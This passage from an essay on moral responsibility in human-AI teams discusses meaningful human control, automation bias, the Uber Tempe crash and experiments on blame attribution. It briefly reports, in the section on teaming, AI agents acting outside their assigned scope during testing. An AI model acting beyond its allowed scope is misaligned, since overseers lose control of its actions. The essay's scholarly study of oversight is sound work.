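The radiologist is a leader only within a single reading. The hospital initiated the arrangement when it bought the system and decided that she would work with it. Within the reading, though, she had the power that Nyholm cares about most. She could have overruled the mark, the tumour was on her screen, and she signed the report. On Köhler's view, she is to blame for the miss if a careful radiologist who knew the risks of this instrument would have looked again, even if the hospital or the maker was also at fault.

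The maker is like the dog trainer. It has to train the system well enough for the job, check it after every change and tell the hospital about the risks. The maker's absence from the reading room doesn't excuse it from these duties, because they come before the reading. It also keeps them for as long as it sends out updates, whereas a trainer usually has no more to do with a dog after selling it.

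Only the hospital deals with both the system's maker and the radiologist, so only it can take responsibility for how their decisions combine. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* points out that a collaboration can produce a wrong result even when each party acts correctly, if its design does not let each monitor the other. Suppose the maker reduces false alarms at its customers' request. The hospital notices that fewer scans need a second look and schedules more of them per day. The radiologist keeps to the schedule, as her job requires, and spends less time on scans that the system has marked as clear. Each decision is defensible, but the hospital should have noticed that together they give a tumour the system overlooks less human attention than before.

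This also partly answers de Jong's objection here. The radiologist and the maker may never communicate, but the hospital employs the radiologist and has a contract with the maker. It can demand notice of every update and pass it on, or refuse to buy from a maker that will not agree. A private car owner has no such influence over a manufacturer, so de Jong's objection is much harder to answer there.

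Everyone may still have done their job well. The tumour might have been so faint that a careful radiologist would have missed it with or without the mark, the maker might have tested the update properly, and the hospital might have given the radiologist plenty of time. The miss would then be an accident in Köhler's sense, and it would be a mistake to look for a leader to blame. The patient would still have gone home untreated, and the hospital would still owe her an explanation.

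## Whether a human leader can control and understand enough

Calling the radiologist the leader of a reading gives her duties, but she is to blame for a bad result only if she had enough control over the reading and knew enough about the machine. Nyholm accepts a version of this condition, since his account covers only machines that people can control. But being able to stop a machine is of little use unless she also understands it well enough to tell when she should.

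### What supervision requires

A supervisor needs time to check the machine's work, the competence to judge it, information about what the machine is doing, and real authority to refuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention a weapons operator whose only task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. The operator is part of the process but decides nothing. A radiologist who has a few seconds to check each scan that the machine has marked as clear is in a similar position, although in principle she could overrule the machine.

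*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes two accidents in which the people in charge lacked competence or information. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly. One of them raised the nose of the stalling plane when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred from a different tank that there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Better training might have saved the aircraft, but the plant's operators also needed a direct indicator of the water level.

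A person can have formal authority over a machine without having full control in practice. A US regulation makes the pilot in command the final authority over an aircraft, yet in an Airbus's normal mode the flight computer overrides any command that would take the plane outside safe limits. A rule about who is in charge is therefore poor evidence of who controls what. This is no argument for removing automation, which, as Elish acknowledges, has made flying much safer. In a hospital, a person's authority can be weakened without any override. The radiologist may reject any mark, but if each rejection takes ten minutes that her schedule does not include, she will probably reject fewer than she should.

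### Supervising a machine or teaming with it

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) compares two ways of keeping control of an AI system while it is in use. Under supervisory control, a person plans the task, programs the machine, monitors it, steps in when something goes wrong, and learns from the experience. Engineers have often described the machine's share of the work on a scale of ten levels. At level three, the machine suggests one option, which the person can reject. This is roughly what the radiologist's software does. At level ten, the machine does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone.

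People who only watch a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing, lose their skills, and become slow to notice trouble. Employers who see them intervene badly then tend to automate more of the work, which leaves them with even less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in 1983 as the "ironies of automation".

Tsamados and colleagues argue that foundation models make it even harder for a person to understand and control the machine. These are large models, such as those behind chatbots, trained on vast amounts of data and adapted to many tasks. They produce more output than a person can check, they are bad at detecting tasks they cannot do, and their behaviour varies so much that an operator may not know what an anomaly would look like. Tsamados and colleagues therefore prefer teaming, in which person and machine reallocate tasks as they work. The person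 contributes throughout, rather than stepping in only when something fails.

Teaming in this sense requires a shared picture of the task and communication, as any team does. The person and the machine must also each be able to commit to a course of action, and they must develop conventions over time. Commitment is particularly useful to a leader because any departure from a plan the machine has committed to is a warning sign, even if the leader could not have produced the plan herself.

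The case for teaming still rests more on the failures of supervision than on any success of teaming. Tsamados and colleagues concede that a shared understanding is hard to achieve with foundation models because their internal representations are difficult to interpret. They also cite a review of 76 studies of human-machine teams, nearly all of which were laboratory simulations. A radiologist who works continuously with a machine may also find it harder to judge its output independently, the same problem that symbiosis raised.

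The proposal by Tsamados and colleagues also changes the leader's role, because it treats control as something that people and machines produce together. The team model examined here reserves the power to overrule and stop the machine for a human. The two are compatible if the leader shares the work and keeps that power. Tsamados and colleagues add that when automation reduces what operators can do, their authority and responsibility should reflect the change. It is unfair for an organisation to automate most of a job and leave the person who holds it with all the blame.

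Both approaches work best if the machine stays within its task, but the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test at OpenAI had acted outside their assigned scope the month before. A leader who watches only the assigned task may not notice such actions.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people can control a machine without watching its every move. Their theory develops "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, and sets two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. They adapted both from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, someone controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. For example, a man with severe agoraphobia may be unable to go outside to help an injured neighbour,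 even though he accepts that he should. His behaviour does not respond to that reason, so he lacks the control that blame requires.

Tracking applies this test to a machine together with the people who use it. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if they did. A system can give the right answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. Software for reading scans could fail in the same way. If a hospital sent its sickest patients to one scanner, the software might learn to recognise that scanner's images. It would then find many tumours there and miss them elsewhere.

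The tracing condition in *Meaningful human control* (2021) requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour and possible effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. A pilot should find out before a flight whether the collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he neglects this, his responsibility for a crash traces back to that neglect. If he checked but an engineer had overlooked a fault, responsibility traces back to the engineer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must make it possible for users to carry out such checks.

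For the radiologist, a check of this kind goes out of date every month. The knowledge that tracing requires may also be divided between people. An engineer at the maker knows how the last update changed the threshold for a suspicious scan, but has never seen how radiologists use the marks when they are busy. The radiologist knows how the reading room works but knows nothing about the threshold. Nobody understands both, so the tracing condition fails even though no single fact is secret. The hospital could create a position for someone who does, but the maker would have to share what it knows.

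The theory leaves open whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a machine under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. It may also follow an instruction perfectly without achieving the instruction's purpose, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes as good "proximal" tracking combined with failed "distal" tracking. For example, if a hospital requests fewer false alarms and the resulting update makes the system miss more tumours, the system tracks the hospital's request but not the patients' interest in an early diagnosis.

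Tsamados and colleagues make the more practical criticism that protocols based on meaningful human control do not specify how much training an operator needs or how predictable the machine must be. The two conditions help explain why someone lacked control, but a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists have enough control will need to measure how well they perform.

### A thousand scans

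Measuring human oversight of an AI system involves counting both the errors the person corrects and the correct results they wrongly reject. In an invented example, an AI system judges 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist checks every result and corrects 80 per cent of the errors, so 10 remain. If she also wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the 950 correct results, she adds 28 or 29 errors, bringing the total to 38 or 39. If she wrongly rejects 6 per cent, she adds 57 errors, bringing the total to 67, more than the 50 the system made alone.

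In general, let *e* be the share of scans that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she corrects, and *w* the share of correct results that she wrongly rejects. She improves on the system only if *c* × *e* is greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). With the figures above, she must wrongly reject less than about 4.2 per cent of the correct results.

This becomes harder as the machine improves. Suppose a better system makes 10 errors in 1,000 results, and the radiologist still corrects 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the correct results.

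| Errors by the system alone | Correct results she wrongly rejects | Errors she leaves | Errors she adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 10 | 28.5 | 38.5 |
| 50 | 6% | 10 | 57 | 67 |
| 10 | 3% | 2 | 29.7 | 31.7 |

Her skill has not changed, but she now triples the number of errors. To be useful, she would have to wrongly reject no more than about eight in every thousand correct results.

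The totals count a missed tumour and an unnecessary follow-up as one error each, though few patients would consider them equally bad. Most scans show no tumour, so most of the radiologist's wrong rejections would probably lead to an unnecessary second examination. A hospital might reasonably accept 57 of those in return for finding more tumours, but somebody has to make that choice and instruct her accordingly. She cannot make it alone, because she sees one scan at a time and does not know her own rates.

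Wrongly rejecting AI advice is a problem in radiology. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. It included only experiments that reported how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. These yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

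People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these experiments tested something close to having a human leader.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together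 90 per cent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Another possible reason, as in the example of the thousand scans, is that a stronger machine leaves a person fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. Combinations of people and machines lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options, such as whether a scan is clear or suspicious, and did better when creating something. Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference, which weakens the case for solving the leader's problem by having the machine explain its answers.

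Later work supports the main finding, though with some doubts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall loss or gain, which might have suggested that the problem would fade with newer systems. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and again found a loss. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 cases that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

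This newer analysis is less reliable than its size suggests. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also differ so much that the average predicts little about any particular hospital. Unlike the 2024 analysis, this one found that people gained more when the AI gave an explanation, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, not as proof that the explanations caused the larger gain.

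Accuracy is only one reason to have a human leader. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case the useful comparison is with people working alone, and people do better with the AI than without it. A radiologist may also notice something that these experiments do not test, such as a sudden change after an update. But if the system alone would make fewer errors, it is very hard to justify keeping her mainly so that the hospital has someone to hold responsible, because some patients end up worse off.

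### Automation bias

A leader can also fail by accepting a machine's advice too readily. A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured this tendency in 44 doctors. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those given error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

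Automation bias explains only part of that difference, because the doctors in the comparison group had correct advice on the same three cases, which presumably helped them. The trial had no group that worked unaided, so it cannot separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. It does show that doctors with recent training, who were free to ignore the machine, still did much worse when it was wrong.

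Experience gives people some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so even they got most of the misleading cases wrong. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so there is little reason to expect drops this large in a hospital.

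If most radiologists would have accepted the wrong mark, it is hard to blame this one for unusual carelessness. But the bias is now well known and therefore foreseeable. The radiologist could protect herself by forming a view before she looks at the mark, if the software allows it. The hospital can check whether the software does, and it has less excuse than she has for ignoring the research, because it decides how hundreds of readings are done.

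### The crash in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash that Parks describes happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The victim was crossing the road with her bicycle. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had looked down shortly before the impact.

The driver could have braked, but Uber had made several decisions that left her alone to watch for hazards and respond. It had suppressed emergency braking by its own software and disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Elish reports that the Volvo would otherwise have been expected to stop in time. Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and had not designed its system to alert the driver to hazards it detected. Arizona had allowed the tests with little oversight.

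Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Later that year, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. The driver, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

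Elish, writing before the conviction, uses the crash to illustrate what she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term covers more than scapegoating, because a system's design can produce the effect. For example, regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly as long as it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that malfunctioned.

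The concept fits the Uber case only in part. The driver had the authority and competence to brake, and she would have had more information if she had watched the road. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a machine that usually needs no help, and had removed the colleague and the braking system that could have made up for a lapse. Her guilt does not reduce the company's. The outcome is unfair because she alone faced criminal charges over the death, whether or not she deserved her sentence.

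Operators do not always take the blame. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, where the press reported a computer error. The overdoses came to public attention only after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not have seen that the machine had failed. The missed tumour is more like the Uber crash. An investigation that stopped at the first clear evidence would blame the radiologist, because the tumour is visible on the scan and her signature is on the report. The effect of a bad update might appear only after someone had compared results from many hospitals.

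### Machines that direct people

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke doubt that humans will keep leading such teams. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), they expect future teams of soldiers and machines to be more like the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body, than the centaur, which has a human head and an animal body. Computers are now very good at strategy and at processing information, while robots still struggle to move through buildings and over rough ground. An army making the best use of people and machines would therefore let AI do much of the directing and people do the fighting.

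This is a forecast about war, and better robots could undermine it. An army can also decide to keep human commanders even if it loses some efficiency. But the evidence on performance shows where pressure to limit their control would come from. If human vetoes make a strong system less accurate, anyone who cares only about results has a reason to limit them, and where lives are at stake, that reason is also moral.

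Something similar could happen in a hospital without anyone deciding on it. The software might first sort the scans by urgency, then set the order in which the radiologist reads them, and later adjust the pace to the length of the queue. She would still sign every report and could reject any of the software's marks. But the software would determine most of her working day, so it would be inaccurate to call her its leader. The people who chose to let it set the order and pace would be responsible for the effects.

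### Training, workload and the people who design the arrangement

Better training is the most commonly proposed solution to these problems. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI when they have been trained to use it. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial had such training and were still misled.

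Help at the moment of decision may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval, from 1.4 to 13.9, allows for a much smaller benefit. The ratings came from three other language models, so a doctor who follows the traffic light is still relying on machines, and the light will not warn of a mistake that all the models make.

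*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) asks whether human-AI combinations perform poorly partly because of how researchers study them. People learn to make good decisions through experience and feedback, and a reader who never finds out which marks were wrong has little chance to improve. Wood's handlers, who learn a system's mistakes during its training, would start with an advantage. A hospital with a finished product could mix old scans with known outcomes in among the new ones. The radiologist would then learn when she tends to go wrong, and the hospital could replace the invented percentages above with real ones.

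Another reply is to give each person fewer decisions. A radiologist who reads 100 scans in seven hours has about four minutes for each, or more than eight if she reads 50. This addresses the lack of time, but it is expensive. If the hospital bought the system to get through more scans with the same staff, halving the workload removes the saving, and longer queues also harm patients. The extra time also doesn't help much if she spends it watching for an error that occurs once a week.

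Dividing the work may be a better way to reduce the number of decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whereas the 2024 analysis had included only three such experiments and could not settle the question. The hospital might let the system clear the kinds of scan it has read most reliably and send all the others, unmarked, to the radiologist. She would do a job she is good at, and nobody would expect her to supervise the rest. But she would have no part in a tumour missed on a scan she never saw. Whoever divided the scans and decided how many misses were acceptable would be responsible for it.

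The last reply shifts responsibility to the people who design the arrangement. Tracing supports this, since a person's failure at the screen may result from an earlier decision about staffing or software. Those who make such decisions usually have more time to think than the radiologist reading a scan. They can also order a trial, collect the error rates and change the schedule. Once they have those error rates, they cannot claim that a miss was unforeseeable. If nobody understands the system well enough to estimate how often it will fail, the decision to use it needs its own justification.

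Moving responsibility up can go too far if it leaves the person at the screen with none. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. A radiologist who knows that she cannot review the marks properly, and signs the reports anyway without telling anyone, has failed in that duty. It would be unrealistic to expect her to resign, but she can report that the schedule leaves no time for checking. After that, the hospital can no longer claim that it believed a human was in control.

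## How people assign blame in experiments

If the missed tumour comes to light, the patient and the radiologist's colleagues will probably decide who is to blame long before anyone works out how much control she had. Psychologists study such judgements by having people do a task or read about a case, changing one feature, and comparing the answers. These experiments can show how people assign responsibility, but not how they should. Most participants would be wrong, for example, if they blamed a radiologist for an error she had no means of detecting.

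The findings still matter to anyone who divides duties between people and machines. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) argues that if rules about responsibility clash with people's intuitions, people may regard the rules as arbitrary and stop complying with them. The findings also help predict whom people will blame in practice, whether or not the blame is deserved.

### A robot as subordinate, peer or supervisor

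In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) ran one of the first experiments on how people respond to robot co-workers. Each of 292 students spent about 20 minutes collecting parts with a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was and carried the bins. Depending on the student, Chip was a man, a robot with a face, hair and a baseball cap, or the same robot in a silver metal casing. The written instructions called Chip the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor. An operator in the next room steered the robot and spoke for it, and about a fifth of the students who worked with the robot suspected this.

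Every student then received the same scores, good for some bins and poor for others, so they had both success and failure to explain. On seven-point scales, they rated how responsible they had felt and how much credit and blame their partner deserved. Students felt more responsible with the machine-like robot (5.02) than with the human-like one (4.64). The robot's rank did not significantly affect how responsible they felt, but they blamed a robot supervisor more (3.83) than a robot peer (3.07) or subordinate (3.13), and gave it less credit.

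Students felt most responsible (5.24) when they worked with a machine-like robot as their subordinate, the arrangement closest to the team model. Hinds and colleagues had predicted this, but they compared that group with all the other robot groups combined, so the robot's appearance alone could have produced the result. The effects were also small, perhaps because neither robot looked very human. A hospital that wants its radiologists to feel responsible might still hesitate to give its software a human face.

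### A tool that gets some of the credit

The radiologist's software advises her and has no body, so it is more like the driving aid that Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied in *Intelligence brings responsibility*. They asked 746 people to judge a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The cases varied in whether the system was active, whether it used speech or a vibrating steering wheel, and whether the car crashed. Participants gave separate ratings for the driver and the system, showing how far they agreed that each was responsible on a scale from −100 to 100.

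After a crash, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower if the system had been active, and the system's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided a crash, the differences were 43 and 137 points. It did not matter whether the system spoke or vibrated. Participants consistently described the system as a tool, but they treated it differently from an ordinary one. When Longin and colleagues gave 194 other people the crash scenarios without the word "AI", neither the driver's responsibility nor the tool's depended significantly on whether the tool was active. The driver's average still differed by 17 points in this smaller study, so the contrast is not entirely clear.

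The word "shared" also exaggerates how much responsibility people gave the AI for a crash. Participants rated an inactive system 143 points below the driver, whose rating could be at most 100, so the system's average was −43 or lower. Adding 47 points brings it to about 4 at most, near the neutral middle of the scale. On average, then, participants were less sure that the AI was not responsible for a crash, but they did not clearly agree that it was. When the driver avoided a crash, they held the driver and the AI about equally responsible. Bahrami suggests in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* that people relax their standards when nobody is harmed, so they credit a machine more easily than they blame it.

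Some participants may have taken "responsible" to mean only that something helped cause the outcome, as a warning can help prevent a crash without deserving praise. But they also answered a separate question about causes, which should have made the distinction easier to notice. If people judged the radiologist in the same way, she would share the credit for tumours found with the system's help and take most of the blame for the ones missed.

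### Lending with an AI or with a colleague

Longin and colleagues found that an active AI lowers the responsibility people assign to the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people that seem to show the opposite.

In the main scenario, participants imagine working in a bank's loan department with either an AI system or a colleague as their partner. The pair checks applicants' documents and decides how much each person may borrow. Later, customers complain of discrimination because the pair set their limits based on their backgrounds instead of their ability to repay. An internal audit finds the team responsible but does not establish which member made the mistake. Participants then use a slider to divide the responsibility between themselves and their partner. In other versions, the error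 is different or the participant judges another employee. The table gives the human's share of the responsibility out of 100.

| Whom participants judged | The team's error | Share beside an AI | Share beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Another employee (602 people, with the next row) | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 |
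| Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Themselves (296 people) | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Another employee (601 people, with the next row) | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Working with an AI rather than a colleague raised the human's share in every version, by 7 to about 14 points. (The paper gives the share for falsified information as both 64.6 and 65.6.) In standard deviations, the differences range from 0.24, which is small, to 0.71. The differences were about as large for a filing error as for falsified information. People generally gave themselves a smaller share than they gave someone else, but they still gave themselves more when working with an AI than with a colleague.

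People paired with an AI took a larger share of the responsibility than people paired with a colleague, but not always most of it. In the version with the smallest difference, they put slightly more than half on the machine. Their answers also varied more, so they apparently agreed less about how to treat an AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They think people see an AI as bound by its instructions and role, and infer that the human had the real discretion. To test this, they asked the 602 people in the second experiment which team member had more freedom, for example to plan the work or make decisions without consulting anyone. On a scale where 50 means equal freedom, the human scored about 71 when working with an AI and 53 when working with a colleague. Statistically, this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points (44 per cent) by which the AI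 raised the human's share.

Two other explanations had less support. One was that people take the blame because working with an AI threatens their self-worth, but participants paired with an AI did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The other was that people see an AI as having less of a mind than a colleague. Participants did see it that way, for instance as less able to tell right from wrong, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

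The evidence for perceived autonomy is only suggestive. Participants rated the members' freedom after assigning responsibility, so some may have called the human freer to justify their blame. Changing the AI's freedom directly, for example by telling some participants that it could approve loans without asking anyone, would give more convincing evidence. One of the three responsibility questions in that experiment also asked who should take most of the punishment. People who see no point in punishing software would choose the human regardless of how free they thought the AI was, which is the situation behind Danaher's retribution gap. The experiment that asked only who was more responsible found the smallest difference.

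The studies also have more ordinary limits. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister them (publicly commit to their analyses in advance), and all the cases involve the same fictional bank. But the effect appeared in all four experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Help compared with what

The studies seem to conflict because they make different comparisons. An inactive warning system does nothing, so Longin and colleagues in effect compared a driver helped by an AI with a driver who had no help. Nyilasy and colleagues compared someone with an AI partner to someone with a human partner.

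Suppose people would give a radiologist 90 points of responsibility for a missed tumour if she read the scan alone, 60 if she read it with an AI, and 50 if she read it with another radiologist. These invented figures fit both findings. Giving a lone radiologist an AI lowers her responsibility by 30 points, and replacing her colleague with an AI raises it by 10. A hospital that replaces its second radiologist with an AI should therefore expect people to blame the remaining one more, even if her work stays the same.

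Hinds and colleagues found no such increase. Students felt about equally responsible with a robot (4.83) and with a man (4.81). But the robot figure is an average of 5.02 for a machine-like robot and 4.64 for a human-like one, and the figure for the man falls between them. An AI system in a bank, without a face or a body, is probably more like the machine-like robot. Hinds and colleagues did not test the difference between that robot and the man, so this only suggests that the two studies agree. Their students were also describing how they had felt during a real task, rather than dividing up the blame for an imaginary one.

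### When people know who did what

In the bank scenario, nobody knows which team member made the mistake. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, varied whether an agent had broken a norm. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than those that didn't, by about the same amount for humans and autonomous machines. People may therefore judge conduct when they know about it, and otherwise rely on assumptions about who had discretion.

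The division of work between a human and an AI also affects blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes cases in which either a human or an AI gives instructions and the other carries out a hack. When the agent had an intermediate degree of agency, participants blamed the one that did the hacking more than the one that gave the instructions. This finding fits poorly with Nyholm's argument that the person who initiates and supervises the work is responsible, but it doesn't refute him, because people can be too lenient towards whoever gives the orders. For the missed tumour, both approaches hold the radiologist responsible, because she supervised the reading and signed the report.

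### Whether the hospital and the maker get any blame

Nyilasy and colleagues' slider had only two ends, so their participants could not blame the bank's management or the company that built the AI. *In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract, reports two experiments that gave participants more parties to blame. In the scenario, an AI system wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants judged the system, the nurse who worked with it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

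In the experiment with 260 people, the nurse either had to approve every decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants blamed the nurse about equally in the first two versions, and the rating changed sharply, presumably downwards, only when the nurse had no control. Blame for the AI hardly changed. Participants apparently did not care much whether the nurse approved each decision or merely watched, a distinction that matters a good deal to engineers and regulators.

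The other experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. When it failed these conditions, participants shifted more blame to the IT staff and the board. The effect was statistically clear but small, explaining about 2 and 3 per cent of the relevant variation. It made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the nurse.

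That result is troubling, because a nurse who works with a badly designed system has less control and deserves less blame. Meier and colleagues found that blaming one agent reduced the blame on the other, but here participants blamed the board more without blaming the nurse less. Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator absorbs the blame, may therefore occur even when people know that others were at fault. A hospital could admit that it bought a poor system, and the public might still blame its radiologist just as much.

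People's knowledge of AI and how much they care about the outcome may also affect whom they blame. Tsumura and Yamada (2025), in *Where Responsibility Lies in Human-AI decision making*, analysed answers from 588 participants about AI systems and robots whose assistance fails. Prior knowledge of AI and robots increased the responsibility participants assigned to the machine and to its developer or provider. Participants also held the developer or provider more responsible when the topic was very important to them. The summary in the conference proceedings does not give the sizes of these effects. If they carry over to medicine, a patient with cancer may be more likely to blame the developer or provider than someone who reads about the case in a newspaper.

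### Tool or employee

A hospital can also change what it calls a machine without changing how the machine works. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, came close to testing the effect of the name alone. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, of whom 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In the experiment that followed, the researchers analysed answers from 813 managers who had 20 minutes to check up to five documents with deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. The managers then divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders and the AI system.

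On average, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference. But among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts, those who read about an AI employee gave themselves about 9 points less blame than those who read about a tool, who gave themselves 51. They also gave the AI about 8 points more, scored 16 per cent lower on finding errors, and were more likely to ask for another review.

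If 23 per cent of the 813 managers belonged to this subgroup, only about 60 read each description. The descriptions also differed in more than the name. Managers in the tool group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with a tool they had recently started using, while ALEX-3 had written its own drafts and had reported to its manager for six months. People have good reason to feel more accountable for a document they produced than for one they received. Wiles and colleagues mark their paper as preliminary, but BCG, the consultancy where most of the researchers work, is less cautious. Its summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 9- and 8-point shifts for a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the subgroup.

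If the result holds up, it is a problem for the team model. An organisation may call its AI a subordinate to make clear that a human is in charge, and that human may then feel less accountable and check less carefully. The result is compatible with that of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants took more responsibility beside an AI than beside a person, because Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool, and a tool leaves people with more of the responsibility to begin with. *What's in a Name?* (2026) also compares AI in the roles of teammate, support and tool, but it examines whether people accept the AI, not whom they blame when it fails.

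### An experiment on symbiosis and teaming

None of these studies compares symbiosis with the team model or describes a machine to participants as an extension of its user. None directly measures people's sense of agency, the feeling while acting that they are causing the result. Hinds and colleagues came closest when they asked students afterwards whether their performance had felt "out of your hands".

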